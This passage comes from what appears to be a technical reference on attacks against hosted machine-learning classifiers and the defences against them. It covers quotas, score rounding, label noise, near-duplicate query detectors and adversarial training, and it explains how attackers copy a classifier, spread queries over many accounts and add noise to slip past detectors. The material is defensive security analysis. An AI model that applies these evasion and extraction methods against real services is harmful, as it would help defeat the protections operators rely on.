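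The attacker needs to know where the centre is now to choose the best poisoned input. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker always knows this exactly, because someone who can observe the same traffic can compute nearly the same average. That average is a surrogate, and it goes out of date as the target changes. If the attacker never updates it and keeps sending inputs at the original edge, the attack is weaker. With full control of the data and n = 1,000, the centre moves 0.95 radii after 3,000 inputs instead of 3, and it can never move more than one. If the attacker controls only a share ν of the traffic, the centre stops at ν radii instead of ν/(1 − ν). The attack that needed 15.2% of the traffic would then need 17.9%, so an outdated surrogate is only a modest disadvantage for an attacker with a small share.

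Refreshing a surrogate of a hosted classifier is harder because the attacker must query the classifier again after each retraining. They could probably use fewer queries by starting from the old surrogate and querying mainly inputs near its decision boundary, where small changes in the target are most likely to alter the label.

However, the attacker may not have to act in every round. Some detectors keep a store of past examples, called a replay buffer, and use it in each update to avoid forgetting old patterns. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that corrupting this buffer once affects future updates.

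## Defences that restrict, alter or monitor the answers to queries

Copying a hosted classifier requires its answers, so an operator can try to stop the attack at the query interface, without changing the classifier. The operator can limit the number of answers or the detail in each, return some false ones, or monitor the queries for signs of an attack. Each defence also burdens honest customers, who use the same interface. None of these defences helps if the attacker trains the surrogate on labelled data from elsewhere, as in the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues.

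### Quotas and prices

A daily quota slows an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that HopSkipJump, the direct boundary search described earlier, needs about 20,000 to 24,000 queries to alter one image when the target has no defence. The table converts this and several earlier query counts into days at DatumBox's free quota of 1,000 calls a day.

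| Attack | Queries | Days with one account | Days with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate for Amazon's digit classifier | 800 | 1 | 1 |
| DatumBox surrogate, active learning | 1,207 | 2 | 1 |
| DatumBox surrogate, 5,000 random tweets and 5,000 for testing | 10,000 | 10 | 1 |
| One image altered by direct search | 20,000 to 24,000 | 20 to 24 | 2 to 3 |
| Multiclass logistic regression, labels only | 26,000 | 26 | 3 |
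| Neural network with 20 hidden units, labels only | 108,200 | 109 | 11 |

The quota slows direct search most, because direct search needs new queries for every input. Altering ten images would take at least 200 days with one account.

Delaying an attacker is most useful when the target changes in the meantime. If the operator retrains every week, an attacker who needs 26 days will collect labels from about four versions of the target, and some of those labels will contradict each other. But an attacker with ten accounts can finish before the first retraining, so the strength of a per-account quota depends on how well the operator checks who opens accounts.

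The operator could reduce the quota to ten calls a day, which would spread the 1,207 queries over 121 days. But few honest customers could use a service that classifies ten texts a day.

Charging per query has the same problem. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list online prices of $0.0001 per prediction at Amazon and $0.0005 at Microsoft. At Amazon's price, even the 108,200 queries in the last row cost only $10.82. To make the 1,207-query surrogate cost $1,000, an operator would have to charge 83 cents per query. A company that filters a million emails would then pay about $830,000 instead of $100. Many honest customers send far more queries than an attacker needs, so they would pay more than the attacker.

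### Hiding or rounding the scores

The operator can also reveal less in each answer, either by returning only the label or, more mildly, by rounding the scores. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, copying from labels alone took 20 to 100 times as many queries as copying from scores, but it still worked. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) note in *BDPL* that rounding works against equation solving, but that attackers can still copy a target with carefully chosen queries and labels alone.

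In the earlier example, the target computes x₁ + x₂ − 4 and converts this into a probability. At (0, 0) the probability is 0.018. If the operator rounds to one decimal place, the attacker sees 0.0 and can't convert it back into a score, so the three-query solution fails.

However, the attacker can search for the inputs at which the rounded answer changes. It changes from 0.4 to 0.5 where the unrounded probability is 0.45, which corresponds to a score of −0.2, and from 0.5 to 0.6 where the score is +0.2. By repeatedly halving an interval along the x₁ axis, the attacker finds these changes at 3.8 and 4.2. The score rises by 0.4 over a distance of 0.4, so the weight on x₁ is 1. Rounding to one decimal place gives the attacker ten boundaries to search for instead of one, and the attacker can use the distances between them to calculate the scale of the weights, which is impossible from labels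 alone.

Hiding the scores does little harm if customers act only on the label, as with Proofpoint's score header, but it does more harm if they use the scores to set their own thresholds or send uncertain cases to a human reviewer.

### Returning wrong labels at random

In their 2017 paper, Shi and Sagduyu also proposed that the operator change a small number of the labels that the target returns, to poison the attacker's training data so that the surrogate learns the wrong boundary. A radio transmitter can use the same idea against a jammer that is learning from its behaviour. The transmitter deliberately makes a few wrong transmissions, which it chooses by its classifier's confidence, to mislead the jammer.

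Falsifying randomly chosen answers probably hurts customers more than the attacker. If 10% of the answers were false, the surrogate would probably lose no more than about 7 percentage points of accuracy, the worst loss that Khan and Abusager measured with that share of wrong labels. Customers would receive the false answers directly, so with two classes, a target that is normally wrong on 5% of inputs would be wrong on 14%.

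The attacker can also remove random noise by asking again. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that this works whenever the probability of a false label, ρ, is below one half for every input. The attacker repeats each query and keeps the most common answer. If ρ is 0.1, the majority of five answers is false less than 1% of the time. Suppose an attack on the undefended target needs q queries and fails with probability at most δ. Against the defended target, the attacker can achieve the same precision, with a failure probability of at most 2δ, using

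8 / (1 − 2ρ)² × q × ln(q/δ) queries

If ρ is one half or more, the labels of a two-class target are useless to everyone.

Better algorithms need far fewer queries than this. Copying the 64-feature linear classifier mentioned earlier took 900 queries without noise and 36,546 when the target gave a false label 40% of the time. The noise raised the attacker's bill for an equally precise copy from $0.09 to $3.65, but it would also have given honest customers false labels at the same 40% rate.

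An operator can store each answer and return it whenever the same input arrives, so that the attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query. But the attacker can send slightly different inputs, which will almost always have the same true label unless they are very close to the decision boundary.

### Noise near the boundary

Adding noise is more efficient if the operator does so only where it hinders the attacker most. *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) explains that only heavy noise changes labels, but that applying it to every input would badly reduce accuracy. The defence therefore adds noise only to the outputs for inputs near the decision boundary.

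Zheng and colleagues use this approach against copying. Their defence sits between a two-class target and its customers and handles each query as follows:

1. If the same input has arrived before, it returns the stored answer.
2. Otherwise, it computes the true label, then raises and lowers each feature in turn by a fixed amount, Δ, and checks whether any of these changes alters the label.
3. If none does, the input is outside the protected zone around the boundary, and the customer gets the true label.
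4. If one does, the input is inside the zone, and the defence reverses the label with probability 1/2 − √(e^(2ε) − 1)/(2 + 2e^ε). It stores this answer for later.

The parameter ε controls how much two answers from inside the zone can reveal about whether their true labels match. The odds of a match must stay between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so with ε = 0.01 they stay between 0.99 and 1.01. Zheng and colleagues call this guarantee boundary differential privacy. At ε = 0.01, the formula gives a 46% chance of a reversed label, although *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) puts it at 48%.

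The noise affects attackers more than most customers because an attacker using active learning queries the inputs that the surrogate classifies with least confidence, and these get closer to the boundary as the surrogate improves. In the earlier example, the attacker looked for the point where the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 4 crosses the x₁ axis. With Δ = 0.5, the zone runs from 3.5 to 4.5 along that axis. The first two queries, at 5 and 2.5, are outside the zone, so the answers are true. The third, at 3.75, is inside, so the answer is almost random. Most later queries also fall inside. After ten halvings, the attacker knows only that the crossing lies within about 0.5 of the estimate, instead of within 0.01.

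Zheng and colleagues tested the defence on two public datasets, one of edible and poisonous mushrooms and one of incomes from census data. For each, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network as targets. The attacker knew the type of target and used binary search to look for the boundary. With Δ = 1/8 (on features that ran from −1 to 1) and ε = 0.01, the defence reduced the match between surrogate and target on inputs inside the zone by up to 12%. It gave little protection against attackers who used fewer than 5,000 queries, and many of the attacks described earlier needed fewer than that. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) notes that the match could still approach 90% with a large number of queries.

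Zheng and colleagues compared this with reversing labels at random everywhere, using logistic regression on the mushroom data. They chose the amount of random noise so that the surrogates matched the target equally well overall under both defences. Inside the zone, boundary noise reduced the match by 5% to 7% more than random noise did. Widening the zone by increasing Δ from 1/64 to 1/8 reduced the match by up to 12%. Adding noise within the zone by reducing ε from 0.64 to 0.01, which raises the chance of a reversed label from 22% to 46%, reduced the match by at most 4%.

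After 20,000 queries, more than 80% of the answers were still true in three of the four tests. If each answer inside the zone had a 46% chance of being reversed, 80% true answers would mean that 43% of the queries fell inside it. Customers should get fewer false answers if their inputs are usually further from the boundary, as Zheng and colleagues expect. A customer whose inputs are mostly borderline would get more false answers, and may also need the classifier most.

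Checking for the zone also takes a lot of computation, because the defence has to classify two extra inputs for every feature. Each query needs 226 extra classifications on the mushroom data and 1,568 on a 784-pixel digit, and would need about 1.6 million on the photographs that Mao and colleagues used.

The noise is also a poor defence against evasion, at least for linear targets. In the example, the attacker's worst estimates inside the zone would put the crossings at 3.5 on one axis and 4.5 on the other. The cosine between the surrogate's and target's weights would still be 0.992, so the attacker would need a step less than 1% longer than with white-box access. Zheng and colleagues left evasion to future work.

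### Averaging out the boundary noise

The guarantee covers two answers at a time, but an attacker can combine thousands. Inside the zone, the defence still returns the true label 54% of the time, so the attacker can send many slightly different inputs from the same side of the boundary and take the most common answer as the true label. Storing answers blocks this only when the attacker repeats an identical input, but the defence still needs to store them. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) describes a later extraction attack that the defence could not withstand without stored answers.

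For linear targets, Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite algorithms whose query counts grow roughly with 1/(1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the noise rate. At a noise rate of 40%, the formula gives a 25-fold increase, but the measured increase was 41-fold. At about 46%, the formula gives a 200-fold increase, which would raise the cost of the 9-cent copy to about $18, or about $30 if the formula underestimates the increase by the same proportion as at 40%. These figures assume noise on every query, so the attack should cost less if the noise is confined to a zone.

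They also tested a defence by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues that randomises the classifier itself. The operator learns a distribution of accurate linear classifiers and draws a new one for each query. Nearly all of these classifiers agree on inputs far from the boundary, so customers get consistent answers there, but they often disagree on inputs close to it. In the original tests on 15 datasets, the error in the attacker's estimate of the weights was typically ten times as large as with a fixed classifier.

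Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that this defence also stopped the active learning algorithms they tried, but they could still copy the target with passive learning, in which the attacker doesn't use earlier answers to choose the next query. Passive learning usually needs more queries, but most of its inputs are far enough from the boundary that the answers are reliable. An attacker who knows about the noise can therefore avoid most of its effect by switching to passive learning, usually at the expense of more queries.

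### Scores that mislead the surrogate

A target that returns scores can return false ones while keeping every label correct. In prediction poisoning, the operator chooses the false scores so that training on them moves the surrogate's weights in the wrong direction.

Suppose an attacker sends the target x₁ + x₂ − 4 the three queries needed to solve for its weights. The true scores are −4 at (0, 0) and −3 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the operator returns −4, −1 and −3.9. All three labels are still "negative", but the attacker calculates weights of 3 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 1. The cosine between these weights and the target's is 0.73, so an evasion attack based on them needs a step 37% longer than a white-box attack does.

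Because the labels must stay correct, the operator cannot always return the scores that the false weights give. At (2, 0), those weights give a score of +2, but the true label is negative, so the operator has to return a negative score. The attacker then has four answers that no single set of weights could produce and may suspect that the scores are false.

An attacker who suspects that the scores are false can discard them and train on the labels. False scores with correct labels therefore can't protect a target better than returning no scores. They do give customers some information, though. For example, Zheng and colleagues describe a method that adds deceptive noise to the scores but preserves which classes rank highest and lowest. A customer who uses the scores as probabilities would still be misled.

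Some defences also falsify answers for inputs that look unlike the target's normal data. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes one that distorts the decision boundary for such inputs. This should have little effect on ordinary customers and hinder an attacker who sends random or synthetic inputs, but it shouldn't affect one who sends real tweets or photographs. The survey rates defences that perturb answers to mislead attackers as strong, but warns that they may need more computation and careful tuning to avoid harming legitimate use.

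### Detecting repeated and near-duplicate queries

Miller and colleagues note that anomaly detection can be used to detect the queries that copy a model. An attacker who locates a boundary by halving sends inputs at shrinking distances, such as 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625, while an honest customer's inputs rarely follow this pattern. PRADA, a detector from 2018, monitors consecutive queries and raises a warning when they deviate from the distribution expected of honest ones.

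An attacker can evade monitoring of individual accounts by spreading the queries over many accounts, so that each sends too few to reveal a pattern. Zheng and colleagues argue that the operator therefore has to analyse all customers' queries together, which leads to many false alarms. Another detector by Kesarwani and colleagues estimates how much of the target a customer could already have learned. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism* criticises this detector for using a decision tree as a stand-in for the target and for assuming that honest inputs follow the same distribution as the training data.

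Stateful detectors store past queries and look for near-duplicates. Blacklight, a detector from 2022, rounds an image's pixel values, cuts the image into short strips and computes a fingerprint of each strip. It flags the image if enough fingerprints match those of earlier queries from any account. Small changes to an image usually leave most fingerprints unchanged, so the thousands of similar images in a direct search should match each other.

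Harmless images can match too. Lee and colleagues noticed that such a detector flags successive frames from a security camera as an attack. Their detector, published in June 2026, therefore adds a second test, which measures how the target's score changes from one query to the next in a group of at least 15 similar queries. During a direct search, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift. The scores of harmless frames should vary without a trend. The operator can run this test even if customers receive only labels.

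They compared the two detectors on five direct-search attacks, mixing the first 50 queries of each search with harmless images. The table gives averages over the five attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries detected | CIFAR-10: harmless queries flagged | ImageNet: attack queries detected | ImageNet: harmless queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
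| Blacklight, tuned to maximise accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The high false-alarm rates for Blacklight depend on the choice of harmless images. Camera frames made up 2,000 of the 7,000 images and caused most of Blacklight's false alarms. A service that receives few images like these would have far fewer false alarms. The new detector's highest false-alarm rate was 9%, for one attack on ImageNet, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 6%.

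Even a 6% false-alarm rate can be too high. If a service receives a million honest queries and 1,000 attack queries a day, a detector that flags every attack query and 6% of honest ones will raise 61,000 alarms, fewer than 2% of them real. An operator who blocked every flagged account would lose many customers. But few services receive as many near-identical images as this test contained. The detector raised no false alarms in a second test with 300 harmless sequences per dataset, including camera frames and noisy copies of a single image.

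It detected attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, while a search needs 20,000 or more. Processing about 30,000 ImageNet queries took only 2.5 minutes without a graphics processor.

### Attackers who know the detector

Adaptive attackers have defeated several stateful detectors. The detectors' general weakness is that they compare images using a fast approximation, because a thorough comparison is slow. An attacker can find changes that cause the approximation to miss the similarity between two images. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this against Blacklight at its recommended settings. An earlier attack, OARS, first probes a detector to learn how much random noise prevents a match, then adds that much noise during the search.

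OARS succeeded against Blacklight on 35% of ImageNet images when combined with HopSkipJump and on 55% with Boundary Attack. It never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, or against the new detector's similarity test on either dataset. Lee and colleagues attribute this to coarser rounding, which forces the attacker to add more noise, and to randomness in the fingerprints, which makes the detector harder to probe.

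The evidence for this robustness is limited. Each success rate comes from 20 images, so the true rate could be as high as 14% even where no attack succeeded. The attacker also had at most 50,000 queries. Most importantly, OARS was designed to evade similarity tests, and Lee and colleagues didn't test an attacker who also tries to hide the drift in the scores. The detector keeps a limited number of query groups and discards those that have gone longest without a new query, so a patient attacker might also be able to wait until it discards their earlier queries.

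### Why varied natural inputs escape notice

Near-duplicate detectors target direct search, but a surrogate attacker doesn't have to send near-duplicates. The DatumBox attackers sent ordinary tweets. In the second test by Lee and colleagues, the harmless traffic included 100 sequences of randomly chosen images from each dataset, and their detector flagged none of them. An attacker who sends varied photographs for labelling produces the same kind of sequence, so the detector should miss that attacker too.

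Lee and colleagues leave surrogate attacks out of their tests, arguing that the surrogate's training data must closely resemble the target's and that copying a complex target takes a lot of resources. Both are real obstacles, but attackers have built useful surrogates from public data, including surrogates for commercial image services.

Some surrogate attackers are easier to detect. Papernot and colleagues created new queries by taking small steps from earlier ones, so a detector may recognise many of them as near-duplicates. A hybrid attacker, who finishes with a short direct search on the target, also sends a run of similar inputs. But detection takes 20 to 45 queries on average, so the attacker might finish a short search before being detected.

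An operator could instead flag accounts that send many queries close to the decision boundary, since active learners prefer such inputs. A detector called Boundary Detection does this by counting queries for which the two most likely classes have similar scores. But honest inputs can also be close to the boundary. In the DatumBox experiment, Shi and colleagues counted 45% to 58% of the random tweets in each run as close to the surrogate's threshold (1,007 of 2,000 in the largest run).

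A run of tweets close to the threshold would be a strong sign of an attack if the operator saw the same scores as the attacker, because an honest customer would send 20 such tweets in a row only about once in a million sequences. But the attacker chooses inputs close to the surrogate's threshold, and a surrogate that disagrees with the target on a third of inputs is a poor guide to which inputs are close to the target's threshold. Suppose that 60% of the attacker's queries are close to the target's threshold, compared with 50% of the average customer's. The difference would be clear over 1,000 queries from one account, but if the attacker split those queries evenly among ten accounts, the difference in each account could easily be due to chance. Customers also differ from one another, and some will send mostly borderline texts for legitimate reasons.

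Boundary noise can give honest customers false labels. If half of their queries fell inside the protected zone, where each label has a 46% chance of being reversed, they would get false labels on 23% of all their queries.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the target's answers that a copy is likely to learn. *Exposing Model Theft* (2023) proposes one as an alternative to perturbing scores, which makes a service less useful to its customers. If a competitor later sells a similar classifier, the operator can query it and, if the pattern appears, use that as evidence of copying. But someone who built a surrogate for evasion has no reason to let anyone else query it, and the watermark doesn't stop altered inputs from fooling the target.

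## Making the classifier itself harder to evade

An attacker who gets past the query interface, or who trains a surrogate without using it, still has to find inputs that the target mislabels. Operators can make these harder to find by training the classifier differently. This usually lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

### Why hiding the gradient fails

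A white-box attacker follows the target's gradient, so several early defences flattened or removed it, a technique called gradient masking. Suppose the spam filter x₁ + x₂ − 4 returns only "spam" or "legitimate". A slight change to an email almost never changes that output, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. But the decision boundary is still 1.414 away from the message at (3, 3), as it was before masking. The surrogate 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 4 has a usable gradient, and a step of 1.442 against this gradient reaches the target's boundary.

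Defensive distillation masks the gradients of a neural network. The operator trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's output probabilities. During training, the operator raises a setting called the temperature, which makes the probabilities less extreme. When the operator lowers it again for use, the second network's probabilities become so extreme that its gradient near the training inputs almost disappears. Papernot and colleagues distilled a digit classifier at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The distilled networks resisted sign steps computed from their own gradients, but sign steps computed from an undistilled surrogate's gradients succeeded at every temperature.

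They also tested digit classifiers trained to resist sign steps, including the one described earlier that a surrogate attack fooled more often than a white-box attack did. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Changes per pixel are measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change used in training | Change used in attack | Attack computed on the target | Attack computed on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
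| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Training on small changes mostly masked the gradient, whereas training on changes of 0.3 made both attacks harder. The very low rates in the third row probably understate the risk of evasion, because a single sign step is a weak attack.

Papernot and colleagues couldn't add altered images at every training step on Google's hosted service, so they added large batches infrequently. The resulting classifier mislabelled 8.75% of ordinary digits and 100% of the altered ones.

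### Smaller gradients through regularisation

Regularisation shrinks the target's gradient, so a given change to the input raises the loss less. This makes the target harder to evade only if the decision boundary also moves away from ordinary inputs, as the earlier example of rescaled weights showed.

Regularisation can move the boundary because it penalises large weights, which favours classifiers that spread weight over many features. Suppose again that the two kinds of suspicious word always appear equally often in real emails. The filters 2x₁ − 4 and x₁ + x₂ − 4 then give every real email the same score, so they are equally accurate on real emails. The squared weights add up to 4 in the first filter and 2 in the second, so regularisation favours the second. To get the message at (3, 3) past the filter, a spammer who can lower only x₁ must lower it by 1 for the first filter and by 2 for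 the second.

The weight penalty reduces accuracy when one feature is much more informative than the others, because it makes the filter rely too much on the weaker ones. With an extreme penalty, all the weights approach zero and the filter gives every email the more common label. The operator therefore has to keep the penalty well below that level, and a spammer who can make large changes may still get through.

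### Adversarial training

Adversarial training builds the attack into training. With θ for the classifier's weights, the operator solves

minimise over θ: the average of max ℓ(x + δ, y), taken over all changes δ of size at most ε

For each batch of training inputs, the operator searches for the changes that most increase the classifier's error, usually with several gradient steps. The operator then adjusts the weights so that the classifier labels the altered inputs correctly.

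In a linear filter, the worst change is the sign step, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the score is x₁ + x₂ − 4 and a spammer can change each feature by 0.5, the score can fall by 1, so spam needs a score above 1 to still be caught after the change. Legitimate mail that an attacker might try to get blocked needs a score of −1 or less. Real emails of both classes fall between those values, so the filter can't protect all of them, and protecting some means mislabelling others that it used to classify correctly.

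Fenaux and colleagues report average clean accuracies of 94.0% for undefended CIFAR-10 models and 87.7% for defended ones. On ImageNet, the averages are 75.8% and 71.7%. The defended and undefended groups contain different architectures, so the gaps are only a rough measure of how much the defences reduce clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026), which studies the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models, also warns about averages over mixed architectures.

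White-box attacks still fool strong defended models on about a third of inputs. *Auto-ART* (2026) reproduces entries from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, as of March 2026. One CIFAR-10 network labels 93.69% of clean images correctly, but only 63.89% when a white-box attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Another network's accuracy falls from 88.74% to 66.10%.

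Transfer attacks do less damage. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, the most damaging combination of attack and surrogate left defended models with an average accuracy of 70.5% on CIFAR-10 and 63.5% on ImageNet, where changes were at most 4.

### Training on attacks from other models

In ordinary adversarial training, the classifier can lower its training loss by making its own gradient misleading, as in the first two rows of the table above. Ensemble adversarial training removes this shortcut by computing the altered inputs on a few fixed, separately trained models. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) reports that earlier work had shown this method significantly improves resistance to transferred attacks.

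In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) take this further by training only against attacks from publicly available models. They assume the attacker downloads a public model to use as the surrogate, without training one or sending many queries. To test the defence, they computed 11 kinds of attack on each of 24 public models. The table gives each defence's accuracy under the most damaging of these 264 combinations. DVERGE and TRS are ensembles whose members learn to have different weaknesses.

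| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% | not tested | not tested |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% | not tested | not tested |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

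PubDef lowers clean accuracy by less than two points and resists these attacks far better than the alternatives. It also generalises well to unseen attacks. On CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and colleagues trained a classifier against one attack method on four public models, and the 260 unseen combinations of method and model lowered its accuracy by only another 1.7 points. The four models were trained in different ways: ordinary training, two kinds of adversarial training and training on corrupted images. Leaving out one of these groups could lower accuracy by about 30 points.

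A white-box attack reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. Square Attack, a direct search that uses the target's scores, reduces it to 8.8% with 1,000 queries. Adding random noise raises accuracy under Square Attack to 79.8% but lowers accuracy on clean inputs to 88.9%.

PubDef is a good defence against attackers who download a surrogate, but its assumption that they can't train their own also excludes the main attack in this reference. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could have the target label a training set and might then bypass the defence, but they didn't test this. A perfect copy would give the attacker white-box access and reduce PubDef's accuracy to zero, while a rough copy might work no better than a public model.

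### Mixed, randomised and replaced models

An operator can also use several classifiers with different decision boundaries, so an input changed to fool one may not fool the others. The operator can combine the classifiers' answers, pick a classifier at random for each query, or regularly replace the one in use.

Suppose the operator picks at random between the filters 2x₁ − 4 and 2x₂ − 4 for each message. An attacker who studies only the first filter moves a message from (3, 3) to (2, 3), and it gets through half the time. Sending it three times gives an 87.5% chance that at least one copy gets through. An attacker who averages the two scores gets x₁ + x₂ − 4 and lowers both features by 1, which evades both filters. The straight-line distance moved rises only from 1 to 1.414.

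If k filters have gradients at right angles to each other, the change grows by a factor of √k. This is close to the best case for the operator, because classifiers trained for the same task usually have partly aligned gradients.

The attacker can average over the filters without knowing each one. A surrogate trained on the target's answers learns from both at once, and a linear surrogate would give the two kinds of word roughly equal weight.

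Hashemi and colleagues used this kind of averaging against several defences, including one that ignores randomly chosen input features. They added different amounts of random noise to each image, recorded the target's raw scores and trained a surrogate to reproduce them. The attack needs raw scores and many queries. In one demonstration, the target had to score 210,000 inputs, made up of 2,100 noisy copies of each of 100 digit images. The attack also checks candidate images on the target. Returning only labels and limiting queries would prevent this form of the attack.

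Training one classifier against several attacks may work better than switching between classifiers that are each trained against one. Sitawarin and colleagues trained four classifiers, each against attacks from a different public model. When the attacker and the operator both chose at random, using the best probabilities for each, the operator's average accuracy under attack was 73.0%. A single classifier trained against all four attacks scored between 90.4% and 96.3%, depending on the attack. The diverse ensembles in the table were no better than adversarial training alone on CIFAR-10, although TRS did better (39.1% against 32.8%) on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes.

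Replacing the deployed classifier regularly should hinder direct search more than other attacks, because an input that barely crosses the old boundary may not cross the new one. A surrogate of the old classifier may still work, since it is a separately trained model of the same task, and Demontis and colleagues showed that attacks often transfer from such models without any queries to the target. Retraining from a new random start or on a new sample of similar data may therefore not change the classifier enough to stop these transferred attacks.

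Keeping the choice of model secret also helps only slightly. Fenaux and colleagues calculated the best strategies when an operator secretly chooses between a defended and an undefended model. Secrecy helped in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points.

### Weaknesses shared by similar defences

Defences developed for the same purpose may fail together. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested this on adversarially trained classifiers and on purifiers, which try to remove an attacker's changes from an image before it reaches the classifier.

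They first showed that the usual test exaggerates transfer. Researchers often allow changes of up to 16 per colour value and count any wrong label as a success, but changes that large can damage an image enough to confuse many classifiers, whether or not they share a weakness. Under those rules, the best of seven attacks computed on an undefended network fooled other undefended networks 71.9% of the time. With changes of at most 4, it succeeded 14.3% of the time. When the attacker needed one particular wrong label, the best rate was 11.7%, even with changes of up to 16.

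These results also point to the size of the allowed change as a likely cause of the conflict described earlier between Awad and colleagues, who allowed changes of 16, and Fenaux and colleagues, who allowed 4 on ImageNet. With changes of 16, a simple attack fooled undefended networks 78.5% of the time when computed on a defended network, but only 6.2% when computed on an undefended one. With changes of 4, the same attack computed on a defended network fooled an undefended network of the same architecture only 5.6% of the time. However, the two tests used different defended networks as surrogates.

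Attacks with changes of at most 4 transferred between adversarially trained classifiers only 5.8% of the time on average, while white-box attacks on the same classifiers succeeded 14% to 42% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that these classifiers are sensitive to changes in similar parts of an image, so they share a weakness. The attacks in the study exploited little of it, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks may exploit more.

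The purifiers did much worse. An attack computed through one purifier fooled systems protected by eight others 58% to 96% of the time. The average was 79.5%, or 80.4% if the classifier with no purifier is included, as Wang and colleagues do. The attack averages its loss over five random runs of the surrogate purifier, so the purifiers' randomness gives little protection. Wang and colleagues infer that switching randomly between similar defences may fail too, but they tested the purifiers one at a time.

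The attacker in this experiment had the exact classifier used with the purifiers. Wang and colleagues argue that this access alone doesn't explain the result, because attacks computed through a simple blurring filter usually failed against the stronger purifiers. An attacker who also had to copy the classifier would probably succeed less often.

### Testing with several surrogates before release

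An operator can attack their own classifier with surrogates before an outsider does. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes using some surrogates that resemble the target and some that don't, since similar surrogates may all expose the same weaknesses. It measures resemblance with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks respond internally to the same inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1. Most convolutional image networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against each other. The paper suggests using more than two surrogates, preferably five or more, with at least one scoring above about 0.55 against the target and one below about 0.35, then estimating the overall risk by regression.

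The proposal is sensible, but Cox and Bunzel report no experiments, so it isn't known whether CKA picks better surrogates than a simpler rule would. The PubDef results suggest also varying how the surrogates are trained. Leaving out defended surrogates can be a serious mistake. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended surrogate lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, while the best from a defended one lowered it by 17.2. For a hosted classifier, the operator should also train a surrogate on the target's outputs, using as many queries as a real attacker could make. Running a white-box attack as well helps detect gradient masking, because a surrogate attack that does better than the white-box one suggests the target's gradient is misleading.

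A good test result can't show that the classifier is safe. Cox and Bunzel cite evidence that transferable inputs form continuous regions with about 25 dimensions. Testing ten points along each dimension would take 10²⁵ inputs for a single region, which is too many for any operator. Sampling can also miss rare failures. If no attack succeeds on 500 randomly chosen inputs, the true success rate of those same attacks could still be about 0.6%. An attacker with a different surrogate or a new method could succeed more often.

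## Protecting the retraining process

A classifier that resists altered inputs can still learn from bad data. An operator who retrains on outside data can guard against this when the data arrives, when choosing which examples to keep, during training, and before releasing the new classifier.

### Controls at intake

The simplest precaution is to store, with each example, who supplied it, when it arrived and where its label came from. These records don't stop an attack, but the operator needs them to limit a source's influence or remove its data later. They also help the operator detect poisoning. If the records show that some of the data is clean, the operator can test whether adding the rest lowers accuracy. Miller and colleagues describe poisoning as harder to detect when there are no time stamps or records of origin to identify a clean part.

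A cap limits how many examples each source can contribute. Suppose 1,000 honest users submit two corrections each, and an attacker submits 500 from one account, which is 20% of the total. A cap of five per account reduces the attacker's share to 0.25%, but an attacker with 100 accounts can supply 20% again. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) warns that one attacker can pose as many users. A cap also protects a small service less. With only 20 honest users, a single capped account still supplies 11% of the corrections. A cap also discards much of the honest work where a few enthusiasts do most of it, as on PhishTank.

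The operator can also give more weight to users who have been right before. If several users label the same email, each is right with probability r, their mistakes are independent and both classes are equally likely, the best weight for each label is ln(r/(1 − r)). The operator can estimate r as (c + 1)/(n + 2) for a user who got c of n checked labels right. A new user then has a weight of zero, a user with eight correct labels out of eight has 2.2, and one with 98 out of 98 has 4.6. An attacker who submits 98 correct labels can therefore outvote two honest users with eight each. Taking over an established account is quicker, and the spammers who used compromised webmail accounts did this. The scheme provides almost no information if most users are new, and the operator needs trusted labels to check users' past labels against.

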